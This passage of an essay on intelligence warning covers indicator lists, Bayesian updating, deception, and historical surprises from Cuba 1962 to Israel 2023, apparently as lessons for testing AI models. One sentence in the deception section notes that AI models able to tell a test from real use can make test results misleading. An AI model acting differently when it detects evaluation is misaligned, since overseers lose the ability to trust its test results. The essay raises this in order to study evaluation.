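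A low rate of false alarms can be misleading too. Grabo estimated that the situation is normal about 95% of the time, so an office that reported "situation normal" every day would usually be right even if it received no information. Evaluators therefore have to check how a warning system performed in the other 5%.

### Signs that do not appear

A missing sign is also evidence. In the example, if collectors search the border thoroughly and find no hospitals, the chance of attack falls from 5% to 2.3%. The sign is absent before 40% of attacks and in 90% of quiet months, so the likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 90.

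However, this works only if the collectors would have seen the hospitals had they been there. If they would notice them only half the time, their silence lowers the probability only to about 3.7%, and if nobody looked, it stays at 5%. Grabo insisted on distinguishing true negative indications, the expected steps an adversary has not taken, from a lack of information. A cable that reads "Troop movements, negative" is of little use unless the collector also lists the roads and depots that were checked. Analysts should also avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting any.

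Analysts often have less chance of seeing an event coming than they think. In 1961, American intelligence collection was better in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world, and analysts expected a leak if anything big was planned. On 13 August, the East German authorities closed the border through the city almost in sight of Western patrols. Grabo later reviewed the reports and could not find any warning that anyone had ignored. The available evidence suggested a milder step, closing the border between Berlin and the surrounding East German countryside.

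### How deception spoils a list

An adversary who knows or can guess what is on a list can hide the signs or produce them on purpose. Military exercises are the classic way to produce them. If the neighbour in the example holds exercises so often that field hospitals appear in 40% of quiet months, the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 1.5. Seeing the hospitals then raises the estimated chance of attack only from 5% to about 7%. The government also faces 38 false alarms in 100 months instead of 9.5, and will probably stop reacting to hospitals.

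Grabo was pessimistic about detecting deception. Her book relies on a study by Barton Whaley, who examined historical cases of military surprise and found that deception nearly always worked, even against people who were skilled at it themselves. The tricks did not have to be new. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese navy issued a written war plan that accurately described its coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but left out Pearl Harbor, which commanders discussed only aloud. A spy who stole that plan would have had a genuine document that gave no warning of the Pearl Harbor attack.

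According to Grabo, the best defence against deception is to watch the "hardware", meaning the forces themselves, because an attacker can easily issue friendly statements but cannot attack without troops and supplies. Analysts should be most suspicious when a government talks peace while its army grows. Grabo also pointed out that deception does less harm to forces that are ready anyway. If the US fleet had routinely dispersed from Pearl Harbor, it would have survived even though every assessment of Japanese intentions was wrong. AI models that can tell a test from real use pose a partly similar problem, though their test results can mislead even if the models don't intend to deceive anyone.

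### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were carrying large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, which survives in part in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They judged that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They recognized that putting medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought such a step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". By then, the first missile equipment had reached the island.

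Kent, who headed the board that drafted the estimate, later defended it. Human observers supplied more than a thousand reports in the six months before the discovery of the missiles. The CIA's inspector general afterwards found eight that could be related to the missiles, and Kent thought that two or three of these should have made the estimators stop and think. None of those had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the estimators reasoned from the Soviet Union's past caution. They knew how angry Americans would be about missiles in Cuba but, as Kent observed, they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders knew it too.

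This is a fair defence of the evidence but a weaker one of the reasoning. The estimators had in effect answered Grabo's question about risk with their own view of the risk. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from Kent's article that knowing about such mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

In 1967 the CIA tested whether Bayes' theorem would have done better. Zlotnick reports that the analysts started from odds of 10 to 1 against missiles in January 1962 and added the evidence as it had arrived. One item was a group of reports that an angry Cuban, possibly Che Guevara, had compared NATO to a belt of bases around the Soviet Union and promised that in September Cuba would be "the buckle". The analysts judged this 1.5 times more likely if missiles were coming than if they were not, then discounted it because the sources were doubtful. Signs of friction between Castro and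 Moscow were slight evidence against missiles and almost cancelled out the "buckle" reports.

By mid-September the odds against missiles had shortened to 3 to 1, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. The method would have supported the September estimate while showing that it was quickly becoming outdated. However, the analysts already knew the outcome when they ran the test in 1967, and they chose the starting odds themselves, which weakens the test. If they had started at 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left the odds at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick concluded that it was safest to report how far the odds had moved.

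Meanwhile, U-2 spy planes, the main means of collection, were gathering little intelligence. They had found anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba on 29 August. According to *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005), officials feared that one of these would shoot down a U-2 and cause an international crisis. On 10 September they replaced a long flight over the island with four short ones that stayed offshore or crossed only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Bad weather then delayed the flights. Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area, in the west, on 17–18 September, but no plane photographed it for about a month.

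During that month the administration cited photographs from the restricted flights to rebut critics in Congress who said that Cuba was becoming a threat. In doing so, it mistook a lack of information for a negative indication. The estimate of 19 September also made the restrictions harder to lift. Officials thought missiles unlikely, so they did not want to risk a plane to look for them, and without such a flight they had no reason to change their minds.

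John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, thought instead that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to stop the U-2s from seeing something, and that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would want to catch up. He had told President Kennedy of his suspicions in August, but many in the administration distrusted him as a hard-liner, and he spent most of September on honeymoon in France. On 4 October he showed colleagues a map of the parts of Cuba that nobody had photographed for more than a month and demanded full coverage. He got one curtailed flight over the west of the island, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013).

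Because there was only one flight, its route mattered a great deal. Accounts of the crisis usually give two reasons for choosing San Cristóbal. Agents had described a sealed-off area nearby, and Colonel John Wright of the Defense Intelligence Agency had noticed that the anti-aircraft missiles there were arranged in a pattern familiar from missile bases in the Soviet Union. These clues narrowed a general worry about Cuba to a question about one place. In a review that November, the CIA (1962) recorded that San Cristóbal had first priority on the flight. The plane photographed the missiles on 14 October, and analysts identified them the next day. A picture of the same place from an August flight, included in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery*, shows no construction.

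Holland warns that histories have made this look tidier than it was, particularly the role of agents' reports in overcoming the restrictions. McCone was right once, but that is weak evidence that hunches should override estimates, since more than 200 earlier reports of missiles in Cuba had gone unconfirmed. Heitchue (2022) describes how the Soviets issued winter clothing to troops bound for the Caribbean to hide their destination, then left the missile sites in plain view from the air. The Americans used a specific hypothesis to decide where to take photographs, but they found the missiles as quickly as they did because the Soviets had not concealed them.

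### RYAN, 1981 to 1984

The Soviet Union also feared a surprise attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers about RYAN, a new programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear strike, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018), published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, includes the text of Andropov's speeches. The Archive elsewhere calls RYAN the largest peacetime intelligence operation in history.

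On paper, RYAN followed the textbook closely. It began with a threat, had a long list of signs, and assigned collectors around the world to watch for them. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covers politics, military forces, intelligence services and civil defence. According to Warrior Maven's *1983 American Provocations Drove the World Closer to Nuclear War*, which summarises a declassified American report, the Soviets had also created a computer program in 1979 to calculate the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators.

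One problem was that many of the signs had little diagnostic value. The best-known instructions to the KGB's London office included watching for blood-donor drives and for lit windows in government buildings at night, but civil servants work late for many reasons. Suppose each such sign is 1.2 times as likely before an attack as at other times. One sign raises a 5% probability of attack to only about 6%. If analysts see ten signs and treat them as independent, the probability rises to about 25%, as high as a single strong sign would raise it. But if one NATO exercise caused all ten, the probability should stay near 6%.

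The instructions also presupposed that NATO was preparing an attack. Unredacted (2014), the Archive's blog, quotes the title of the telegram that Moscow sent to London in February 1983, which ordered officers "to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, who worked in the London office while secretly spying for Britain, later said that officers reported alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them, and that Moscow took the reports as confirmation. In terms of the theorem, headquarters counted its fear of an attack twice, once in the prior odds and again in the evidence that fear had produced.

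In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which simulated the release of nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* draws on the same American report, which found that at least some Soviet leaders thought the exercise might conceal a real attack. During the exercise, Soviet intelligence officers abroad received orders to look for signs of an imminent attack.

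The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* puts the peak of Soviet fears between 1982 and 1984 and notes that historians still disagree about how close this came to war, partly because many records remain secret. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, thought the scare was more likely genuine fear than propaganda. Another CIA article, quoted by the National Security Archive, called Soviet fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane", given how hostile relations were. Andropov was worried before RYAN began, so the program probably did not create the fear. But it treated thousands of ordinary events as possible signs of attack, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it recorded reassuring evidence equally well.

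### Ukraine before February 2022

Thirty-eight years later, in the autumn of 2021, Russia moved large forces towards Ukraine for the second time that year. Several governments looked at much the same build-up and disagreed about what it meant. The American and British governments came to believe Russia would probably invade. Many French and German officials thought President Putin was more likely to be bargaining. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in late January 2022 that talk of imminent war was spreading panic. Russia invaded on 24 February.

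Newspapers published commercial satellite pictures of the Russian troops, so everybody could see them. But troops alone had limited diagnostic value, because Russia had gathered about 100,000 soldiers near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced their withdrawal without invading. A better sign came at the end of January 2022, when Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies to the border area. Blood for transfusion does not keep for long, and an exercise rarely needs much of it. However, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied the report, so governments also had to decide whom to believe.

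Russia practised the kind of deception that Grabo thought easiest to detect. On 15 February its defence ministry announced that some units were returning to base after exercises. American and NATO officials looked at the hardware and said that more troops were arriving.

The disagreement seems to have been mainly about intentions. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. These were sensible answers to Grabo's fourth and fifth questions. Russia's losses were indeed enormous, and it failed to take Kyiv. But the decision to invade depended on how Putin judged the likely losses, and French analysts made much the same mistake as Kent's board made about the Soviet leadership in 1962.

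The Americans may also have known more. They reportedly had secret intelligence about Russia's war plans, and although they shared a good deal with their allies, they probably didn't share every source. Some Europeans also discounted what they heard because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. An ally who trusted a report less than Washington did could reasonably reach a lower probability after reading it.

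This warning falls somewhere in the middle of the spectrum Ikani proposes, which runs from full success to complete failure. The United States and Britain correctly warned publicly of the invasion weeks ahead. But they did not persuade several of the governments that most needed to prepare, and many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

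## When did requirements cause governments to miss a surprise?

In the argument over Ukraine, every government was at least asking whether Russia would attack. Requirements could do more harm if they directed attention away from the threat entirely. Official inquiries and declassified reviews of six other surprises suggest that this happens, though less often than the inquiries' critics tend to assume. The table gives a rough judgment of each case. This section covers Iraq and India in the most detail because they concern a technical capability, which makes them the closest of the six to AI.

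| Surprise | Where attention mainly went | Main failure | Part that requirements played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment, found in 1991 | Centrifuges and other modern methods | Nobody asked about an old method | Large, but experts without official lists missed it too |
| India's nuclear tests, 1998 | Hostile states and places with US troops | Thin collection, then disbelief | Moderate |
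| Iran's revolution, 1978–79 | Soviet missiles, regional diplomacy, the Shah's circle | Little collection on the opposition | Large for the missing facts, smaller for the wrong forecast |
| 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda in general, mostly abroad | Nobody asked about hijacked aircraft as weapons, and agencies did not share what they knew | Too many requirements, and a crucial one missing |
| Attack on Israel, October 1973 | Whether Egypt had the weapons it was thought to need | Disbelief | Small |
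| Attack on Israel, October 2023 | Iran, Hezbollah, and rockets from Gaza | Disbelief | Small to moderate |

### Iraq's old-fashioned route to a bomb

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, usually to about 90% for a weapon. By the 1980s specialists expected a country enriching uranium in secret to use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Governments restricted exports of centrifuge parts, so a suspicious order for them was a useful sign of a secret programme.

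Iraq worked on centrifuges too, but it put most of its effort into electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which the United States had used to make the Hiroshima bomb. An EMIS machine, or calutron, fires charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land in a different place from the heavier ones. The process is slow and uses a huge amount of electricity, and most experts thought no one would bother with it again.

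UN inspectors found Iraq's electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Two of them, Davis and Kay (1992), estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole nuclear programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The main EMIS plant, at Tarmiya, had eight separators running when the war began and room for 70. At full capacity it could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, though the inspectors did not know whether Iraq would have got that far. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced only about 685 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 3%.

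No government seems to have published its requirements for Iraq from those years, so anyone judging them has to infer them from what the agencies saw. The agencies were interested in whether Iraq wanted a bomb. But on 16 January 1991 the air campaign's target list contained only two nuclear sites, according to FAS, and inspectors later found more than 20. Analysts noticed Tarmiya during the war and guessed that it was one of the two things they already had in mind, a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They learned by luck that it mattered, when a pilot diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

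Iraq had also planned to avoid the signs that others were watching for. It rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. Calutron parts were not subject to export controls. Iraq ordered the big iron cores in Europe as rough castings, to specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home. Tarmiya had no air defences and no rows of fences, although the land around it was a military exclusion zone. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that Iraq had chosen the enrichment method described most completely in the published scientific literature.

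Davis and Kay call the neglect of electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) "a major prewar intelligence error". They think part of the mistake was judging the method by its 1940s performance. Iraqi engineers had updated it with microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing, and designed the machines to run more than half the time. AI testers could similarly dismiss an old technique that cheaper computing has since made practical.

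A search that covers only one method can also make analysts too confident that there is no secret programme. Suppose a hypothetical country has a 15% chance of running a secret centrifuge programme and a 5% chance of running a secret programme of some other kind. Collectors who look only for centrifuges would detect four out of five centrifuge programmes and none of the others, and they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a secret programme falls from 20% to about 9%, and more than half of that remaining risk comes from methods that nobody looked for. An analyst who treated the whole 20% as centrifuges would put the remaining risk at about 5%.

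Davis and Kay say that independent experts, who had no collection list to follow, also overlooked EMIS. Even after the first inspections, some of them found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on such an unpromising method. The agencies' narrow list probably reflected a belief that nearly everyone in the field shared, and the agencies would still have held that belief without a list.

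There was at least one exception. Gsponer (2001) says in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use the method. But Davis and Kay date Iraq's first work on it to 1982, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, so either Iraq's interest was older than the inspectors thought or Gsponer was partly lucky. In either case, it was possible to conceive that Iraq might use the method.

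The agencies also missed parts of Iraq's centrifuge program, even though they were watching for that method. That October, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the coalition had left alone a site called Furat, which was making centrifuges, because it looked like general industry. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) lists foreign machine tools for centrifuges, as well as calutron parts, among the things unknown before the war. Iraq was therefore partly a failure of collection, and the requirements can't fairly be blamed for all of it.

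A question that did not assume a particular method might have worked better. Tarmiya had its own 175-megawatt substation, and somebody could have asked why a site with no obvious product needed that much power. Iraq had buried some of the cables, which would have made this harder to spot. It was also nobody's job to combine the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material, had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. It had the power to call for special inspections but never did, and no other country had asked it to carry one out in Iraq.

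### India's nuclear tests

American officials had been asking about an Indian bomb for decades. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) includes a 1961 requirements statement on whether India could and would build nuclear weapons. In 1966 the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi to report on five topics, including activity in remote areas that might be a test site. Such activity was an excellent indicator by Grabo's standards.

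India still surprised the United States with its first nuclear test, in May 1974. By then, finding out whether India would test had become a lower priority. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that the White House was preoccupied with Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing. State Department analysts had warned in January 1972 that collection had only a "relatively modest priority" and that India could probably hide its preparations. In August 1972 the agencies jointly put the chance that India had decided to test at roughly even. Reviewers later thought the estimate should have been 60–40 in favour, but an even chance was already a good reason to look harder. Instead, the agencies produced less on the subject over the 20 months before the test.

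The official post-mortem, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), found that someone had specifically requested satellite photographs, apparently of the desert where the test took place, but the analysts never asked the photographic interpreters to examine them. The requirement had successfully directed a satellite, and the unexamined photographs may have contained evidence of the coming test. The post-mortem recommended giving nuclear proliferation a much higher priority. According to the National Security Archive, a follow-up two years later found that the recommendations had had little effect, partly because the people who set collection priorities were unsure how much policymakers cared.

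The system worked in late 1995, when American agencies watched India's nuclear test site at Pokhran intensively and saw signs of preparations. The photographs were hard to interpret. In emails that Burr (2013) published, analysts called them "clear as mud" and puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one day to the next. The American ambassador showed a satellite photograph to an aide of the Indian prime minister and warned against a test. India did not test, but the prime minister was ambivalent anyway and may never have intended to give the final order.

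In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won power on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 11 May India tested nuclear weapons, and American intelligence had given no warning. The CIA director gave a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, ten days to find out why. His report was still classified eight years later, but Jeremiah described its conclusions to the press.

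Priorities partly explain why U.S. intelligence missed India's nuclear tests. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) explains that the agencies checked the Pokhran test site regularly but not constantly. Burr adds that satellite pictures could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. PDD-35 ranked the spread of nuclear weapons high, but it ranked hostile states higher, and India was not one of them. Jeremiah therefore recommended that important issues within a single country compete on more even terms with the so-called rogue states, on which the agencies collected intelligence of every kind. He also thought that commanders with troops in the field sometimes received more intelligence coverage than they needed.

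Officials also reviewed most of the tiers only once a year, and the new government took office less than two months before the tests. The election of a party that had promised nuclear weapons should have triggered an immediate review. Jeremiah similarly said that the agencies should have increased their coverage when the BJP came to power, even if that meant covering other subjects less.

But disbelief probably mattered at least as much. Both intelligence officers and policymakers assumed that Indian politicians would break a manifesto promise, as Western politicians often do, rather than risk sanctions. A CIA paper of 13 April 1998 on the new government's prospects hardly mentioned nuclear weapons, and Richelson suspects that India's habit of preparing tests and then holding back helped reassure analysts. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory thought India's technical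 ability was too poor for its scientists to want a test. Yet in August 1996 the BJP's leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, then in opposition, had asked the American ambassador, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded that he favoured a test.

India had also become better at hiding its preparations. Indian officials had learned roughly what American analysts looked for from the photograph that the ambassador showed in 1995. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes crews working at night and returning heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn, while scientists wore army fatigues. Clark also repeats a story that India staged missile preparations on the opposite coast to draw the satellites away. Jeremiah, who had access to the secret record, gave the story little credence.

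India hid its preparations better in 1998 than in 1995, so the contrast between the two years does not prove that closer watching would have caught the 1998 tests. Jeremiah divided the blame about equally between American failings and Indian secrecy. Senator Richard Shelby was harsher, calling the failure "colossal" in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998). The document also repeats Jeremiah's finding that nobody below the director and deputy director had the authority to coordinate collection and analysis across the agencies. The South Asia specialist Christine Fair argues that only the date should have come as a surprise, since the BJP had often said what it meant to do.

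Jeremiah did not think that a warning would have stopped the 1998 tests. If he was right, a requirement to find out whether India was about to test would have produced an answer too late to help prevent the tests. Asking the embassy in 1996 what might change the BJP's mind would at least have left time to use the answer.

### Iran before the revolution

Mass protests in 1978 and early 1979 brought down the government of the Shah of Iran, an important American ally. The CIA commissioned a review from one of its officers and a political scientist. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) examined the information the agency's analysts received between mid-1977 and November 1978 and how they interpreted it.

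The United States had deliberately given Iranian domestic politics a low priority for years. The National Security Archive (2019) lists Washington's higher priorities, including arms talks with the Soviet Union and the Middle East peace process. Within Iran, according to Open Briefing, the United States cared most about its listening posts in the north, which tracked Soviet missile tests. American officials seldom met the Shah's opponents because doing so could have put such interests at risk.

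Devlin and Jervis noticed an "obvious circularity" in this. Officials gave Iran's politics a low priority because they believed the country was stable, and they had little reason to doubt its stability because they knew little about anyone outside the elite. A 1976 review of the embassy's reporting found it very satisfactory on most topics. The review recommended wider contacts, but by the summer of 1978 nobody had interviewed a rank-and-file protester. Analysts did not know whether 10,000 or 100,000 people were marching, or what the exiled religious leader Ruhollah Khomeini was telling followers on the cassette tapes circulating in Iran.

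This is the clearest of the six cases of a priority causing a gap in collection, though it is less clear that the gap caused the surprise. Notes to a congressional report, reproduced by CIE, show that a daily intelligence summary described growing unrest from January 1978 and reported that month that the Shah's Islamic opponents were stronger than at any time since 1963. Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution as an intelligence failure*, used computer analyses of the diplomatic cables and found that officials in Iran reported the protests but were slow to stress how serious they were.

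Analysts were optimistic because they believed that the opposition would split and that the Shah would use force if things got bad enough. Almost no evidence could weaken either belief, because a united opposition could still split later, and when the Shah held the army back, analysts took it as a sign that the situation was not yet serious. Over the whole period, they produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could fall. Devlin and Jervis thought that managers should have worked out which questions mattered most instead of asking for more summaries of the latest riots.

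That would have been a requirement of sorts, although aimed at analysts rather than collectors. It is hard to say whether it would have worked. Devlin and Jervis thought that knowing the views of ordinary Iranians would have been extremely valuable but would not have led to a clear prediction. They could think of no earlier case in which unarmed crowds had overthrown a ruler whose army was still loyal. Few academics or journalists predicted the revolution, although they were free to ask whatever they liked. *Policy Perception and Misperception* recounts that President Carter complained sharply that November about the quality of the intelligence he received. But the neglect of Iranian politics had been partly Washington's own choice.

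### 11 September 2001

Terrorism was a stated American priority well before al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. In December 2002, the Joint Inquiry by the congressional intelligence committees reported that the White House never formally updated PDD-35 as the threat grew. Officials raised the priority of some subjects but lowered it for hardly any. By September 2001 the NSA had about 1,500 formal requirements, which contained almost 200,000 essential elements of information. A collector cannot work out from a list that long what to do first, and officials complained to the inquiry that the priorities were too broad to be useful. In a December 1998 memo, the CIA director, George Tenet, had declared war on al-Qaeda and called for no resources to be spared. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the memo had little effect on the other agencies.

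Apparently none of the 200,000 items covered the signs of a plot to use hijacked aircraft as weapons. The Joint Inquiry counted a dozen reports since 1994 that terrorists might attack with planes, but no agency had assessed the idea. The Commission based its complaint that nobody had really tried the established warning methods largely on this. The CIA's counterterrorism centre had not imagined such an attack from the attackers' point of view. The Commission argued that if it had, it would have seen that the hard part was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. Collectors could then have looked for suspicious flight students.

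The FBI came across such people anyway. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about extremists at flight schools, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had very little flying experience but had been paying to train on a jumbo jet simulator. Nobody connected the memo with the arrest. A written indicator might have prompted someone to do so, and of the six cases this is the strongest argument for having requirements. But the Commission was reasoning backwards from a plot it already knew about. A centre that listed every imaginable attack would also have had to watch for attacks using lorries or boats, and for poisoned reservoirs.

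Requirements had little to do with another of the best-known failures. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, held an American visa, and in March that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put them on the watchlist until late August 2001. Both men were among the September 11 hijackers. The information had been requested and collected, but it reached the people who could have acted on it much too late.

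### Israel in 1973 and 2023

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and neutralise its air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated for the Israeli government, blamed this assumption, which became known as "the concept". It came from good Egyptian sources and was probably accurate until autumn 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft.

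The concept worked like an indicator with a very large likelihood ratio, because it implied that there would be no war until the aircraft arrived, whatever else collectors saw. They saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing at the front and, from 4 October, the Soviet Union flying its advisers' families home. On 5 October the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, still considered war unlikely. He had been right to doubt an alarm that spring, which had led to costly preparations for a war that did not come.

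So Israel had asked whether Egypt would attack and had collected most of the answer. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph has shown that collection was also incomplete, because Zeira did not activate some special listening devices that other leaders believed were running. But that decision also came from Zeira's confidence that nothing was about to happen. A longer list of questions would probably not have changed it, but a deadline for rechecking the concept might have.

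Fifty years and a day later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli military's own inquiries, summarised in February 2025, found that commanders had believed for years that Hamas wanted calm and could not mount a large invasion. At worst, they had expected a raid at up to eight points along the border, but Hamas attacked at about 60. The military had also given Gaza lower priority than Iran and Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon.

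This ranking did affect collection. The New York Times reported soon after the attack that Israel's signals intelligence unit had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' hand-held radios a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. But Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year in advance. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, a senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed fighters' phones switching to Israeli networks. Officers discussed the signs overnight but did not order a general alert.

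The main failure was again disbelief, though confidence about Hamas also became a reason to listen to it less, a weaker form of the circle seen in Iran. An army investigating itself may prefer to blame a shared misconception because no single officer is responsible for it. However, the leaked plan and the analyst's warning, which became public before the inquiries did, also suggest that disbelief was the main failure.

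### Would better questions have helped?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic argument that governments miss surprises for reasons other than their requirements. She concluded that American officials had plenty of relevant signals before the Japanese attack of December 1941, but that these were buried in far more irrelevant noise. That autumn, for instance, codebreakers read a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor by area. The message looks damning now, but Japan was also asking for reports on ships in other ports at the time.

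The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter. He argued that Pearl Harbor was mainly a failure of collection, because no intercepted message ever mentioned an attack there. Israel in 1973 fits Wohlstetter's account better than Iran does, because analysts cannot pick a signal out of the noise if nobody has collected it. But her account is not an argument against requirements, because she thought that people notice a signal only if they have a hypothesis that makes it meaningful, and a good list of questions supplies such hypotheses.

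Richard Betts, a political scientist, was more pessimistic. In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, he argued that the worst mistakes usually come from leaders who do not act on adequate warnings, and that reorganising the agencies does little about this. In his view, the evidence is ambiguous and nearly every reform has drawbacks, such as more false alarms. Best agrees that surprises are unavoidable, mainly because governments sometimes do things that look irrational from outside, as India's did in 1998.

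The 9/11 Commission, Jeremiah, and Devlin and Jervis, however, all thought that somebody could have asked better questions. They may have been right about those particular questions, but it is harder to show that anyone would have thought of them beforehand, since investigators know which question mattered and the people they investigate had hundreds to choose from. Better questions seem most likely to have helped with Iraq and the hijackings, where the missing question was easy to ask and somebody outside or lower down had already raised the possibility. They seem least likely to have helped Israel, whose intelligence services already had the answer both times. Measures such as appointing a devil's advocate are meant for cases like Israel's.

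These six histories don't show how often requirements cause governments to miss a surprise. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, and they rarely investigate a warning that worked or a year in which nothing happened. Suppose that intelligence services with strict lists watch 60 threats and miss six, while services without lists watch 40 and miss ten. A historian who studies only the 16 misses will find six cases in which a list misdirected the service, and could make a convincing case that lists are dangerous. Yet the services with lists missed 10% of their threats, and the others missed 25%. Devlin and Jervis saw this problem in 1979 and urged the CIA to examine its successes and false alarms as well. India's abandoned test of 1995 is the closest thing to a success in these six histories, and it is well documented largely because of the failure that followed it.

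## Does asking first narrow what people notice, and what counteracts it?

To test whether people with a list of questions miss more than people without one, an experimenter can hide the same surprise in material given to two groups and give only one group a list. Histories of surprise cannot provide this comparison. Few such experiments exist, and most are small. Their subjects were mainly students, doctors and junior intelligence analysts, so the results apply to people who test AI models only by analogy.

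### A gorilla in the data

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) came closest to directly testing whether asking first narrows what people notice. They gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what it concluded from the data. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a waving gorilla.

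Students who had hypotheses could test them by calculating averages and correlations, and they very often skipped the graph. Of these 19 students, 14 missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher reported that the students without hypotheses were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Those students found it at about two and a half times the rate of the others, 64% against 26%.

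With only 33 students, the result could still be partly luck. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculated in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, that the data were about six times as likely if hypotheses make people miss things as if they make no difference. That is as strong as the evidence from the field hospitals in the border example. Someone who started out undecided should now be about 86% confident that the effect exists, though its size remains very uncertain. Another 11 students gave up early or never started. They came disproportionately from the group with hypotheses, but that could easily be chance.

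The students with hypotheses were also explicitly invited to report anything else, and nearly three-quarters of them still missed the gorilla. An agency should not expect much from adding "and anything else of interest" to the end of a list of requirements.

Expectations can also affect what people report seeing. In a later experiment with 171 students, 42 of the 119 who expected a positive correlation saw one, compared with 7 of the other 52 (Yanai and Lercher, 2021, *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*). The KGB officers who looked for NATO's war preparations may have had a similar problem.

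### Can anyone look without a question?

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argued in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that the gorilla experiment proved very little. In their view, nobody explores data without some expectation, and even choosing to calculate a correlation involves a guess about what matters. They also thought the gorilla was irrelevant to the students' task, just as a cloud's resemblance to a gorilla is irrelevant to a meteorologist studying the weather. They compared the experimenters to a magician who distracts people and then reveals what they missed.

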